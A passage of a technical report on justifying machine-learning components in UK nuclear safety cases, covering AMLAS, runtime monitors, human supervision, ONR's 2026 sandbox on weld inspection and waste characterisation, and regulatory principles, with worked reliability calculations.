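Paterson and colleagues describe several other applications. One team used AMLAS for AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The team found the scope and safety requirements particularly hard to define because sepsis and its treatment involve so much uncertainty. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model might contribute to them. Another team produced a full safety argument for a wildfire alert system, organised around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

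*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) mentions further work on learned driving components, including the part of the Baidu Apollo system that predicts how other road users will move.

These projects show that teams in different industries can follow the process, but not that their systems have fewer accidents as a result. Paterson and colleagues describe the published studies as "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning. They also list basic open questions, including how to define precise safety measures for a model and how to justify the four tests of data on safety grounds. Their main lesson is that safety is a property of the whole system, so developers have to combine AMLAS with a process that covers the rest of it.

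### What the records are worth

One objection to AMLAS is that good records do not establish a low failure rate, as Littlewood and colleagues argued for conventional software. The test results in an AMLAS safety case do not establish one either if the testers deliberately chose difficult cases. SMIRK's developers chose its 25 driving scenarios to cover combinations of conditions, so the scenarios were not a random sample of real demands. Even with a random sample, 25 successes would only support a claim that the probability of failure on demand is below about 0.11, with 95% confidence.

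Supporters can reply that the records allow other people to find weak claims, and SMIRK is good evidence for this. Its developers published their requirements and detailed counts, so anyone can find the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits or the high miss rate for the construction worker. If they had reported only that the component detected 94.4% of pedestrians, outsiders could not have found either problem.

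But the independent testers had the same figures and still concluded that the component met every requirement. The records are useful only if someone looks for faults in them. An assessor could have found both problems with SMIRK by comparing each test limit with the written requirement and recalculating the miss rate for each figure.

The objection is therefore valid against anyone who infers a pfd from compliance with AMLAS, but it does not justify doing without the records. In UK nuclear practice, most of these records would support the case for production excellence. The verification results might not count as independent confidence building, because the testers can belong to the supplier's own project, as SMIRK's did. The duty holder would still need its own tests, on data the supplier has never seen.

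## Monitors, guards and human supervisors around a learned component

A duty holder that cannot show that a learned component is reliable enough can still try to show that the system around it is safe. Adelard expects most justifications to take this form. In its 2026 report, Adelard judges that learned components cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications, because nobody can clearly define their expected behaviour and testing covers too little of it.

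These limits matter less when the reliability target is modest. ONR initially accepts a pfd of 0.1 for a class 3 system. Supporting that figure at 99% confidence takes only 44 failure-free tests, few enough for people to judge the results by hand.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is more positive, reporting indications that suitable architecture may allow duty holders to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. This is compatible with Adelard's judgement, which concerns the component rather than the whole system. But ONR based its view largely on research and discussions of proposed uses, not on years of operation, and it states that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

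### Three ways to justify a component that sometimes fails

According to Adelard, a duty holder could justify using a learned component by arguing that the system tolerates the component's failure, that something else prevents the hazard, or that the benefits outweigh the added risk under ALARP. A single system may need different arguments for different hazards.

Tolerance is the simplest approach. Suppose a learned model adjusts the steam flow to save energy, and a mechanical stop prevents the valve from opening far enough to overheat the vessel. Every position the model can choose is then safe, but as Adelard points out, the same would be true if a random number generator controlled the valve. The duty holder still has to show that the model does the job better than a conventional controller. The duty holder must also consider sequences of outputs, since a model that moved the valve every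 second could wear out a part that the site needs for emergency shut-off.

A duty holder might instead argue that the component cannot affect safety, for example because it only looks for patterns in old maintenance records. This argument fails if an engineer postpones a repair because of the results.

When a learned component's wrong output could cause harm, a person or another system has to prevent that harm. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) gives the example of a learned function that shuts down equipment, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. In another example, a simple decision tree can veto the decisions of a more capable neural network. Adelard bases its risk ratings partly on whether failures can be detected, so a safety-critical function is rated medium risk if conventional monitors or people can easily detect its failures and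 high risk if they cannot.

The third claim is that a system adds some risk but removes more elsewhere. Suppose workers enter a radioactive area 100 times a year and receive one unit of dose each time. A robot could do the work, but it gets stuck on five jobs in 100 and somebody has to retrieve it. If the dose from each retrieval is two units, the yearly total falls from 100 units to 10. If it is 30 units, the total rises to 150. The robot fails equally often in both cases, so the justification for using it depends on how dangerous it is to recover from a failure.

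Adelard doubts that a component could meet the ALARP test if it brought only a slight improvement on some inputs and introduced significant new hazards. The duty holder also has to compare the component with the best practicable alternative, which may be a conventional machine.

### What monitors can check

A monitor detects signs of trouble and triggers a safe response. Bloomfield and colleagues described three kinds in their 2021 report, and Adelard used the same division in 2026. The table shows how they apply to the camera system that stops a site vehicle when a person steps in front of it.

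| Monitor | What it checks | Example | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions and inputs are within the range the component can handle | A light meter prevents the vehicle from moving in the dark | Nobody can reduce "a scene like the training data" to a few measurements |
| Health | The component's internal state, or how stable its answers are | The vehicle slows if tiny changes to the image alter the answer | The component can be consistently wrong |
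| Behaviour | Whether outputs stay within set limits | A program rejects a report that a person moved 50 metres in a second | A wrong answer can be within the limits |

Environment monitors work best when a simple instrument can measure the condition that matters. If the camera images are not a reliable guide to the light level, Adelard suggests changing the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and monitoring the light level. The duty holder could also restrict the component to conditions that are easier to check, but would then use it less often.

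Behaviour monitors are more useful for checking a number, such as a valve position, than a classification, such as "no person". Even for numbers, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a component's output can change sharply after a minor change in its input. If both outputs are within the limits, the monitor may not detect the change.

Each monitor also needs a safe response, such as slowing the vehicle, stopping it or handing control to a person. Bloomfield and colleagues use conventional software for these recovery actions. In their example they also keep machine learning out of the monitors, because the monitors need a higher degree of assurance than the component they check. Overcautious monitors can create hazards too, for example by repeatedly stopping a vehicle on a busy road.

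Some tasks allow a check before anyone uses the output. For example, an engineer can run an AI-generated design through a conventional simulation and discard it if it fails. Adelard notes that a high failure rate may then be acceptable, provided the check can identify the good designs. When good designs are rare, the check must be very accurate. If one design in 1,000 is good and the check wrongly passes one in every 1,000 bad designs, about half of the designs that pass will be bad.

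### Safe, effective and operational regions

Adelard uses three regions to help designers decide where a monitor should intervene. In the safe region, the system does not cause a hazard. In the effective region, the supplier has evidence that the component works well. The operational envelope is where the site normally intends to use the component, and it should lie within both other regions.

Suppose a learned model sets the target temperature for each batch in the steam vessel. The vessel is safe up to 150 °C, the supplier has tested the model between 115 °C and 148 °C, and the site intends to run it between 120 °C and 144 °C. At 110 °C the vessel is safe, but the model may set a poor target and spoil the batch, so a monitor could switch to a fixed setting. At 155 °C the vessel is unsafe whatever the model does.

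The monitor has to act before the vessel leaves the safe region. If the temperature rises another 6 °C after the valve closes, the monitor must close the valve before the temperature exceeds 144 °C. A slow thermometer would require an even lower limit.

Tighter limits make the system easier to justify but reduce the benefit. Suppose the best temperature for a batch is equally likely to be anywhere between 120 °C and 144 °C. If the site restricts the model to between 126 °C and 138 °C, the model can choose the best temperature for only half of the batches. A conventional controller may then do nearly as well.

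The problem grows when safety depends on several variables. If one chemical becomes dangerous at 140 °C and the monitor cannot detect which chemical is in the vessel, it has to keep every batch below that temperature. A more sophisticated monitor could be less restrictive, but it would be harder to verify.

ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing some as operating experience accumulates. It advises duty holders to design for this flexibility from the beginning. However, experience within tight limits is weak evidence about what happens outside them. A year of successful batches between 126 °C and 138 °C does not show that the model chooses well at 143 °C. The site could record what the model would have chosen without the limits, but it would still need a way to judge those choices.

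### How much protection a monitor adds

Suppose the camera system misses 5% of people who step in front of the vehicle. A separate radar monitor should stop the vehicle when the camera misses someone, but it fails on 10% of people. The chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = P(camera fails) × P(radar fails, given that the camera has failed)

If the failures are independent, the second term is 10%, and the pair misses 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of people, or one in 200. The next table keeps the same averages but assumes that both devices miss more people in heavy rain, and that their failures are independent within each kind of weather.

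| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 2% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 32% | 64% | 20.5% |
| Overall | 100% | 5% | 10% | 2.1% |

The pair now misses one person in 47, more than four times as many as multiplication predicts. Testers who measured each device separately would not discover this, because each device's average is unchanged. They need to test the two together, in the conditions most likely to make both fail.

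The 10% must include failures of the response as well as of detection. If the radar detects 90% of people but the vehicle stops in time for only 95% of those, the monitor prevents harm in 85.5% of cases and fails in 14.5%.

The pair cannot fail more often than the better of the two devices, however strongly their failures are linked. A duty holder with no evidence of independence can therefore claim the monitor's own failure rate, as long as the learned component cannot interfere with the monitor. The safety claim then depends entirely on the monitor, and the learned component must be justified by some other benefit, such as stopping the vehicle more smoothly.

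Bloomfield and colleagues also consider combining several sensors. If five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1%. If a parked lorry hides 5% of objects from all five sensors, and each sensor still detects 90% of objects overall, the majority will detect only about 95% and miss roughly six times as many objects.

Another approach is to keep a running model of the surroundings and compare each sensor's readings with the model's predictions. If one camera's readings conflict with everything else, the system can treat this as a sensor error. If most sensors' readings differ from the predictions, something in the surroundings has probably changed. Rain tends to cause inconsistent errors, which the comparison can reveal. But if none of the training data included a certain kind of object, every sensor may miss it and the comparison will not reveal the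 error.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many designers want a monitor that recognises when an input is unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Adelard warns against relying heavily on it. The detector has to learn from the training data, so it has many of the same assurance problems as the component. The methods also assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data the component will receive in use, and some reduce the component's accuracy.

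The second network in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, is a detector of this kind. It cut false detections by about 93%, but within 50 metres it rejected about 9% of the images of the construction worker, compared with about 0.3% of the images of the other two people in the test.

The network may have correctly classified him as unfamiliar. The danger came from the system's response, which was to act as if no pedestrian were there. Braking for every unfamiliar object would have protected him, but the car would also have braked for the pyramids and other solid shapes. Neither response was safe in every case, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not have solved the problem.

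False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. The developers could raise the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of familiar images. If it then caught half of the unfamiliar ones, a third of its alarms would be genuine, but it would miss 50 unfamiliar images instead of five.

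According to Bloomfield and colleagues, testing such a detector may also take more varied data than testing the component, because the testers need examples the developers did not think to include. Adelard therefore recommends making the component itself more robust to unfamiliar inputs, and using the hazard analysis to explore what would happen if it failed on one.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

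Many models produce a confidence score with each answer. Adelard says that nobody should interpret these scores as probabilities or base reliability calculations on them. Under this advice, if a camera system reports "no person" with a score of 0.99, a user should not assume that it has a 1% chance of being wrong.

One method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe shows why. The model produces a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the developers move the prediction towards the correct answer T before they measure the error:

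adjusted prediction = cP + (1 − c)T

A low c therefore reduces the error, but the developers penalise low confidence, so the model learns to give a low c only where it would otherwise make a large error.

Suppose a photograph contains a person, so T is 1, but the model's prediction P is only 0.3. The adjusted prediction is 1 − 0.7c. If the developers use logarithms to measure both the error and the penalty, and give the penalty a weight w, training minimises:

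−ln(1 − 0.7c) − w ln(c)

The minimum is at c = w ÷ [0.7 × (1 + w)], so c is 0.48 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.71 with a weight of 1. The photograph and the prediction are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the developers' choice of penalty. The score can still help to rank answers by how doubtful they are, but testers have to find out which scores are acceptable, and do so again whenever the model changes.

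Attribution-based confidence instead measures how stable the model's answer is. The monitor makes many slightly altered copies of an input, mainly changing the features that most affect the answer, and counts how many copies produce the same answer as the original. If 97 out of 100 agree, the score is 0.97. A broken model that always reports "no person" would score 1. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this method suitable for monitoring a component's health but not for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the model may give the same wrong answer to every copy.

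Developers can use a test set to check how often answers with a given score are correct. Even if 99% of answers with a score of 0.99 are correct on that set, the proportion may change when the mix of inputs changes. The score is then least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, where monitoring is most important.

### Conditions for human supervision

If automatic monitors cannot detect enough failures, designers often add a person. Adelard distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in command, the system performs specific tasks only when a person requests them. A human in the loop approves key decisions. A human on the loop watches the system and intervenes when necessary. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, with a human in command for more critical applications or for introducing a new system.

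Supervision works only if the supervisor can recognise a problem and bring the system to a safe state in time. Suppose the site vehicle travels at 5 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 2.5 metres to stop once the brakes are on. A supervisor who takes one second to notice the problem and brake stops it within 7.5 metres, but one who takes five seconds needs 27.5 metres. If the camera misses a person 10 metres ahead, only the supervisor who reacts in one second prevents the accident.

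Human supervisors find it harder to stay alert when failures are rare. A disengagement occurs when a human driver takes over from an automated car. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues cited 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles, or about one every 12,700 miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a safety driver would watch the car for about 420 hours between disengagements, which is more than ten working weeks. A more reliable car would give the driver even less practice at taking over.

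People may also trust the system too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Adelard describes how users who have seen a system succeed on easy cases may trust it on difficult ones, or keep trusting it after data drift has made it less reliable. Conversely, if fewer than 2% of alarms are genuine, as in the earlier example, operators may start to ignore them all.

An explanation of each output could help operators judge when to intervene, but only if it is correct and understandable. Adelard finds that current "explainable" AI does not meet this standard. An independent measurement is more useful. For example, an operator who can compare a model's temperature estimate with a thermometer does not need to know how the model produced it.

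Designers can also simplify the operator's task. Adelard distinguishes between detecting an error, explaining it, controlling its effects and correcting its cause. An operator who suspects that the steam valve should be closed can close it and leave the explanation to specialists. This works only if closing the valve is safe and the site does not punish operators for unnecessary shutdowns.

ONR is also concerned that staff will lose skills. If a model does a task for ten years, staff may no longer be able to do it or recognise a bad result. This matters most where people make the final decision or have to take over when the model is unavailable.

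### The supervisor as a "liability sink"

A duty holder may add a human supervisor without establishing that this person can prevent an accident. Adelard warns that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for errors that may be hard to identify or explain, although the duty holder remains legally responsible.

The charge is strongest when the supervisor sees only the model's output and the wrong answers look plausible. It is weaker when the supervisor has independent information, enough time and the authority to stop the system. A safety case that relies on supervision should therefore include evidence of how often supervisors catch errors, as it would for a radar monitor.

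The duty holder could obtain this evidence by planting known errors during normal work. If supervisors catch all 29 of a representative set of planted errors, this supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 10% of such errors. But if the duty holder plants an error every day, supervisors may be more alert than they would be for a real error that occurs every ten weeks. The duty holder could address this by continuing to plant errors at the same rate after the system enters service, so that supervisors normally work under the trial conditions.

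A model can also monitor the operator, raising an alert if its output differs from the operator's decision. Adelard thinks this could reduce mistakes in complex or monotonous work while leaving the final decision to the operator. A failure of the model then does less harm, provided the operator does not start to rely on it to catch every mistake.

### Integration into the system: AMLAS stage 6

Monitors and supervisors depend on assumptions about the equipment and its surroundings. The last stage of York's AMLAS process requires developers to record these assumptions and check them as they install the component. Paterson and colleagues divide the stage into four activities.

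| Activity | Record | Example for the site vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the assumptions | Deployment assumptions log | The camera is two metres above the ground and supplies 30 images a second |
| Validate the hardware and software | Validation report | The installed camera and software library match the log, or tests show that the differences do not matter |
| Test the integrated component | Test plan and results | The vehicle still detects people when its computer is also running the navigation program |
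| Complete the argument | Safety argument for deployment | The records support the claim that the installed component meets the system's safety requirements |

The argument has to cover the whole period of use, so Paterson and colleagues include two kinds of monitoring. One of them, online monitoring, compares the component's performance with its safety requirements while it runs, and the system switches to another component or mode if the performance is inadequate. They cite work by Denney and Pai, who developed monitoring indicators and recovery mechanisms for uncrewed aircraft that use neural networks while taxiing.

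Online monitoring is hard because the vehicle has no correct label for each image against which to check its output. It cannot count the people it has missed unless something else detects them. In practice, it often has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as disagreement with the radar, and these signs have the weaknesses already described.

Offline monitoring checks for wider changes that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable. For example, the site might open a new walkway where people step out closer to the vehicle. The component could still meet its original requirement while the risk of an accident rises.

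Developers repeat stage 6 whenever they update the component. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, but it wants duty holders to assess the effects of each change. Engineers can do this for a replacement camera if they can compare its images with those from the old one, but it is much harder for a retrained model.

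## Weld inspection and waste sorting: two nuclear applications

Few nuclear sites anywhere use learned components in operation, particularly for work that affects safety. The most detailed UK proposals come from a regulatory sandbox, a trial discussion between regulators and companies about what evidence a new technology would need. ONR reported in April 2026 on the sandbox, which covered two applications, inspecting welds and characterising nuclear waste. The waste application includes two systems, one for measuring sludge and one for sorting solid items.

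### Who took part and what they concluded

The project ran from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR (2025) announced government funding of about £250,000. Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building Hinkley Point C, contributed the weld application. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manages closed power stations, contributed the waste systems. ONR worked with the Environment Agency, HSE, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and the University of York.

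For each application, the participants held a two-hour technical session, a half-day workshop to draft a safety argument, and a full day of detailed discussion in person. They used three claims from a mock case: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes an earlier sandbox that used the same framework in 2023.

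ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the 2026 proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. The finding is limited because the participants discussed what evidence a safety case would need but did not assess a finished case. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate ONR team would judge any real application.

ONR's funding proposal for the sandbox, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), aimed to speed up the use of AI as well as to study it, although ONR promised to keep an open mind about the results. ONR (2026) released the proposal in reply to a freedom of information request but withheld some technical, cost and partner details as commercially sensitive.

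### Inspecting weld radiographs

A radiograph is an image made by passing radiation through a weld. Radiographers examine the image for defects such as pores, wormholes and lack of fusion, where the metal has not fully joined. A missed defect could eventually let radioactive material leak.

Under the proposal, one model would clear each film or flag it as defective. A second would grade the flagged defects as acceptable or "actionable", meaning somebody has to deal with them. Both models would stay fixed after training. The target, which ONR describes as the current industry standard, is to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence.

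Suppose testers choose 29 films with actionable defects, and the models detect all 29. If the true detection rate were 90%, the chance of this result would be 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. That is just below 5%, so the result meets the target. To allow one miss, the testers need to plan for 46 films and see at least 45 detections.

The target has to apply to both models together. If the first flags 90% of actionable defects and the second correctly grades 90% of those, the pair catches only 81%.

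### What 29 detections leave unproved

A good overall result can hide poor detection of rare defects. If 28 of the films show pores or wormholes and only one shows lack of fusion, detecting that one rules out only a detection rate below 5% for its type. To support the 90% target separately for each of the three types, testers would need 29 detections of each type without a miss, or 87 in total.

The size of the defects used in testing matters too. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2023) reports that heat treatment left high residual stress in one of the plant's welds. The inspection method had been qualified to find defects of 10 mm by 60 mm, but the safety margin now required it to find defects of 5 mm by 30 mm. A model that passed a test on the larger defects might still miss the smaller ones.

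If the 29 films show five different defects, photographed several times, they may count as only five independent tests. Five successes support a detection rate of only about 55% with 95% confidence.

The test also does not measure false alarms. ONR reports that the developers trained and tested the models on images of each type of defect, without any normal images. A system that classified every film as actionable would therefore score 29 out of 29. On 9,900 films of sound welds, a false alarm rate of 10% would produce 990 unnecessary alerts.

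The films that the models pass are the greatest concern. Suppose a project has 10,000 films, of which 100 show an actionable defect. If the models detect 90% of these, they miss ten. If a radiographer then reviews a random 5% of the films that the models passed, the sample has about a 60% chance of including none of the ten.

A radiographer working alone with the same detection rate would also miss ten defects in 100, so replacing the radiographer with the models need not make inspection worse. But if the radiographer reviewed every film as well, and their errors were independent of the models' errors, together they would miss only one in 100. Using both would give up much of the labour saving, but a duty holder that used the models alone would have to justify the extra missed defects under ALARP. ONR roughly estimates the benefit to a typical new power station at £20 million.

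ONR describes the radiographer's role in two ways. In one, the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and periodically checks the cleared films. In the other, the radiographer only samples the models' decisions. The duty holder would have to decide which role applies before calculating the risk, and also decide who checks defects that the second model grades as acceptable.

### Measuring sludge

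The sludge system would advise an operator how far to fill a waste storage skip. A camera films drops of sludge, a learned model outlines each drop, and established algorithms use the drop's changing shape to estimate the sludge's strength. A qualified person makes the final decision.

A wrong estimate could matter because sludge can retain hydrogen, which must not reach a flammable concentration in or around the waste container. In the University of Leeds' *Easing the pressure on nuclear waste*, a Sellafield manager says the easiest solution would be to put less sludge in each box, to allow for the most hydrogen it could retain. However, this would probably require significantly more boxes. ONR cites a published Sellafield estimate that the sludge system could save £100 million to £500 million.

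The preliminary target is for the model to be right on at least two drops in every set of three. If it is right on each drop with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of meeting the target in one set is:

3p² − 2p³

If something affects all three drops equally, such as a dirty camera lens, the model may get all three right or all three wrong. The chance of success is then only p.

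| Accuracy per drop | Sets that meet the target, independent errors | Sets that meet the target, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 74% | 67% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 95% |

A model that is right on two-thirds of drops overall would therefore miss the target in about a quarter of sets, even if its errors were independent. To meet the target in 99% of sets, it would need about 94% accuracy per drop. If its errors were fully shared across the drops in a set, it would need 99%, and filming more drops would not help.

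The output is a number, so the target must also define which estimates count as right. If two of three estimates are within an acceptable range, the middle estimate is too, so the operator could safely use that one. The average could fall outside the range if the third estimate was extreme. The duty holder would also need a stricter limit on errors that lead to overfilling than on errors that waste space.

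The developers had not yet produced the training data when ONR reported. They were likely to use a test rig to drop materials with known properties. This would give them reliable labels, but they would still have to show that the materials look and behave like real sludge.

### Sorting solid waste

The sorting model would identify specific items by sight, which operators currently do by hand. A separate gamma detector, which does not use AI, would then check their radioactivity. The aim is to sort waste faster and separate intermediate-level waste from less radioactive waste, which is cheaper to store and dispose of.

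The model currently detects about 80% of items. ONR reports that the existing process, which combines careful human inspection with gamma checks, produces no misplaced items, and the developers want to preserve that record. ONR does not say how many items were checked. If 1,000 items had been independently checked and none were misplaced, we could say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

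The importance of the 20% of missed items depends on what the model is designed to detect, which ONR does not specify. The table compares two possible designs.

| What the model picks out | If it misses an item | If it picks the wrong item |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level items from intermediate-level waste | The item stays in the more expensive route | An intermediate-level item could enter the low-level route, but the gamma check may stop it |
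| Intermediate-level items, with the rest treated as low-level | The item enters the low-level route without a gamma check | A low-level item could enter the more expensive route, but the gamma check may correct this |

In the first design, misses reduce the savings but do not misroute intermediate-level waste. In the second, a model that missed 200 of 1,000 intermediate-level items would misroute all 200. The site could prevent many of these errors by also checking the remaining waste with a gamma detector.

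Even then, the detector cannot catch every mistake. Some waste emits mainly alpha radiation, which a gamma detector does not measure, and metal around a source can block part of its gamma radiation. The detector also cannot detect other reasons an item may be unsuitable for a disposal route, such as its chemical contents. The manual process may have achieved its record partly because people noticed such problems, so the duty holder can't assume that the gamma check alone will maintain it.

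### Lessons for requirements, data and people

ONR wants duty holders to decide the balance between misses and false alarms when they write the specification. None of the published targets fully sets that balance. The weld target covers only misses, the sludge target does not distinguish dangerous errors from cautious ones, and the 80% figure for sorting does not show where the missed items go.

Data on weld defects is scarce because good manufacturing leaves most welds without any. ONR therefore wants developers to consider at the start whether they can use synthetic images or data from other applications. Such data could help train the weld models, but detecting 29 artificial defects would be weak evidence that a model can detect real ones, unless the developers could show that the two kinds were sufficiently alike.

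ONR expects an assessment after any change, and this should cover the inputs, the data quality, the model's behaviour and any safety functions that depend on the output. For example, a new X-ray source could change the contrast of every radiograph.

ONR still considers human specialists essential. They would help select training data, validate the system, monitor its performance and overrule its outputs. These tasks would be difficult for a radiographer who saw only a small sample of films and gradually lost practice. Participants in the 2023 sandbox recommended that users begin with "a spirit of distrust", but recognised that an operator might eventually have to justify overruling the AI.

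Transferring a model to a new use also requires a fresh assessment. If developers trained the weld models on submarine components, they could not simply reuse the results at Hinkley Point C, where the metal, equipment and likely defects might differ. ONR expects general lessons from one project to speed up the next, but the 2023 participants thought the duty holder should presume that the old training data are inadequate unless it can demonstrate otherwise.

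### The 2023 pilot and numerical claims

The 2023 sandbox examined AI for assessing the condition of plant structures and for controlling a robot in a glovebox, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. An industry forum paid Adelard to write parts of the mock safety cases and run the discussions.

ONR and the Environment Agency reported that they could not then make a numerical reliability claim for an AI component. Where its failure could have significant consequences, they recommended assuming a failure probability of 1 until better methods became available. For the robot, the main safeguard would be a container strong enough to withstand any force that a faulty arm could exert. The safety case would then not depend on the model controlling the arm correctly.

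This assumption would remove much of the benefit of the 2026 proposals. The sludge operator would have to allow for the worst plausible sludge in every skip, in case the model's estimate was wrong. The weld inspectors could claim no protection for films that only the models had examined. The sorting system would lose less of its benefit if the site checked all the waste by other means, because the model could still speed up handling.

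The 2026 findings do not settle whether the assumption still applies. There is a reasonable case for relaxing it for a fixed model with one task and a target modest enough to test. But the developers would have to test the model on representative defects, sludge or waste items, and the published proposals do not yet include evidence from such tests.

### York's work on decommissioning robots

Researchers at York have studied a more ambitious use of AI in dismantling nuclear sites. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a robotic arm that learns to handle objects in a glovebox by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The researchers built a physical test rig with two cameras and 3D-printed "fuel pellets", and a simulated copy of the rig for training.

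The team began with two hazard analyses, one of failures in the system's functions and one of software hazards. These led to requirements for classifying and placing objects correctly, handling them safely, completing the task and keeping the glovebox intact. The team then adapted York's AMLAS process. Because the arm learns in simulation, the safety case must also show that the simulator's physics are accurate enough and that the simulated glovebox resembles the real one.

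The analysis assumed that the objects were already disentangled and that the autonomous system was solely responsible for safety. The second assumption makes the requirements demanding, whereas participants in the 2023 sandbox looked for safeguards outside the AI. A real site would probably need both approaches, and would have to deal with tangled waste before relying on York's results. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) reviews the experience of applying SACE, a related York method that covers the whole autonomous system.

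### Progress since April 2026

By early December 2026, apparently no one had publicly announced that a site had deployed any of the sandbox applications or that ONR had approved one. ONR plans to review progress with its partners in early 2027.

A related waste-sorting project, Auto-SAS, has the clearest timetable. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) committed up to £9.5 million over four years to build a robotic system for the closed Oldbury power station in South Gloucestershire. The system would use several kinds of sensor to separate low-level from intermediate-level waste. The first phase runs until August 2027 and should deliver a working system in an environment without radioactive material. The second phase includes a demonstration with radioactive waste at Oldbury.

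## What UK regulators and technical standards require

The UK has no general statute on AI safety, so each regulator applies existing law. A company that sells the same image classifier to a power station, a hospital and a taxi firm therefore has to deal with three sets of safety rules.

| Sector | Who makes the case | Who accepts it | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Site licensee | ONR | ALARP |
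| Health IT | Manufacturer, then the organisation that uses the system | A clinical safety officer in each | Criteria that each organisation sets |
| Medical devices | Manufacturer | An approved body, or the manufacturer itself for the lowest-risk class | Risks acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients |
| Defence | Contractor and Ministry of Defence project team | Senior military or civilian duty holders | Tolerable and ALARP |
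| Automated vehicles | The company that seeks authorisation | Secretary of State for Transport | At least that of careful and competent human drivers |

### Nuclear principles under revision

ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against its safety assessment principles. These are mostly guidance, and a duty holder may depart from them if it can show that its own approach is equally safe. The legal duties come from Condition 23 of the standard site licence, which requires an adequate safety case, and the 1974 Act, which imposes the ALARP duty.

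The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has been rewriting its safety assessment principles, which date from 2014. It consulted on a draft from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (ONR, 2026). The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR, 2026), has no chapter on AI. Its software principle covers "programmable safety systems", a wider term than the old "computer-based" because it includes chips with configurable logic.

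ONR's draft principle keeps the substance of the two-legged justification in milder language. *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) quotes the existing principle, which calls for "excellence in all aspects of production" and for diverse, independent checks. In the draft, ONR asks for a good production approach and an independent assessment whose extent depends on the reliability claimed. Neither version explains what good production means for a trained model.

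Several of the draft's general principles would still restrict learned components. The last column below is an inference from them and not ONR's wording.

| Subject | What ONR expects | Likely effect on a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Safety systems avoid complexity and reveal internal faults as they occur | A neural network is complex and gives no sign that an answer is wrong |
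| Claimed reliability | The claim allows for novelty, uncertainty and the relevance of past experience | Good results at another site count only if the inputs are similar |
| Human action | On a power reactor, nobody should need to act for about 30 minutes after a fault to deliver a critical safety function | An operator is rarely an acceptable backup for a model that must act within seconds |
| Changes to logic or data | Staff can make changes only through secured maintenance facilities under strict control | A safety system cannot retrain itself in service |
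| Operational systems | Their faults do not place excessive demands on safety systems | A model that controls the plant badly can add risk even if the protection system works every time |

In its consultation document, ONR (2026) also proposes replacing the radiation doses it calls "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels". Once a site meets these levels, inspectors should not seek further improvements. The level would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 millisieverts a year for people on site who do not work with radiation, and from 0.02 to 0.1 for people off site. ONR stresses that these are not targets for duty holders, whose duty under the 1974 Act still applies at lower doses. It intends to update the risk framework again when it has the findings of a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk.

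The new levels might help a duty holder whose equipment limits the harm a learned component can do. If the strongest movement a robot arm can make would not expose anyone to more than a very small dose, the duty holder does not need to know how often the arm's model fails. The levels are much less useful for a component whose failure could cause a large dose, because someone then has to estimate how likely that failure is.

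ONR has also revised its advice on safety cases. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes ONR guidance meant to make safety cases a practical tool for the duty holder again. Earlier in the year, government, regulators and industry agreed principles on applying ALARP, as ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) reports. Shorter and clearer cases would be easier to review, but they do not establish how much evidence a duty holder needs for a learned component.

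### Four regions of nuclear AI

ONR addresses the subject most directly in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper with the Canadian and US nuclear regulators, CNSC and NRC. The regulators state that it contains neither requirements nor guidance, and that approval by one of them would not bind the others. They sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts.

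| | People decide, with help from AI | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3: for example, help with designing a safety system | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection |
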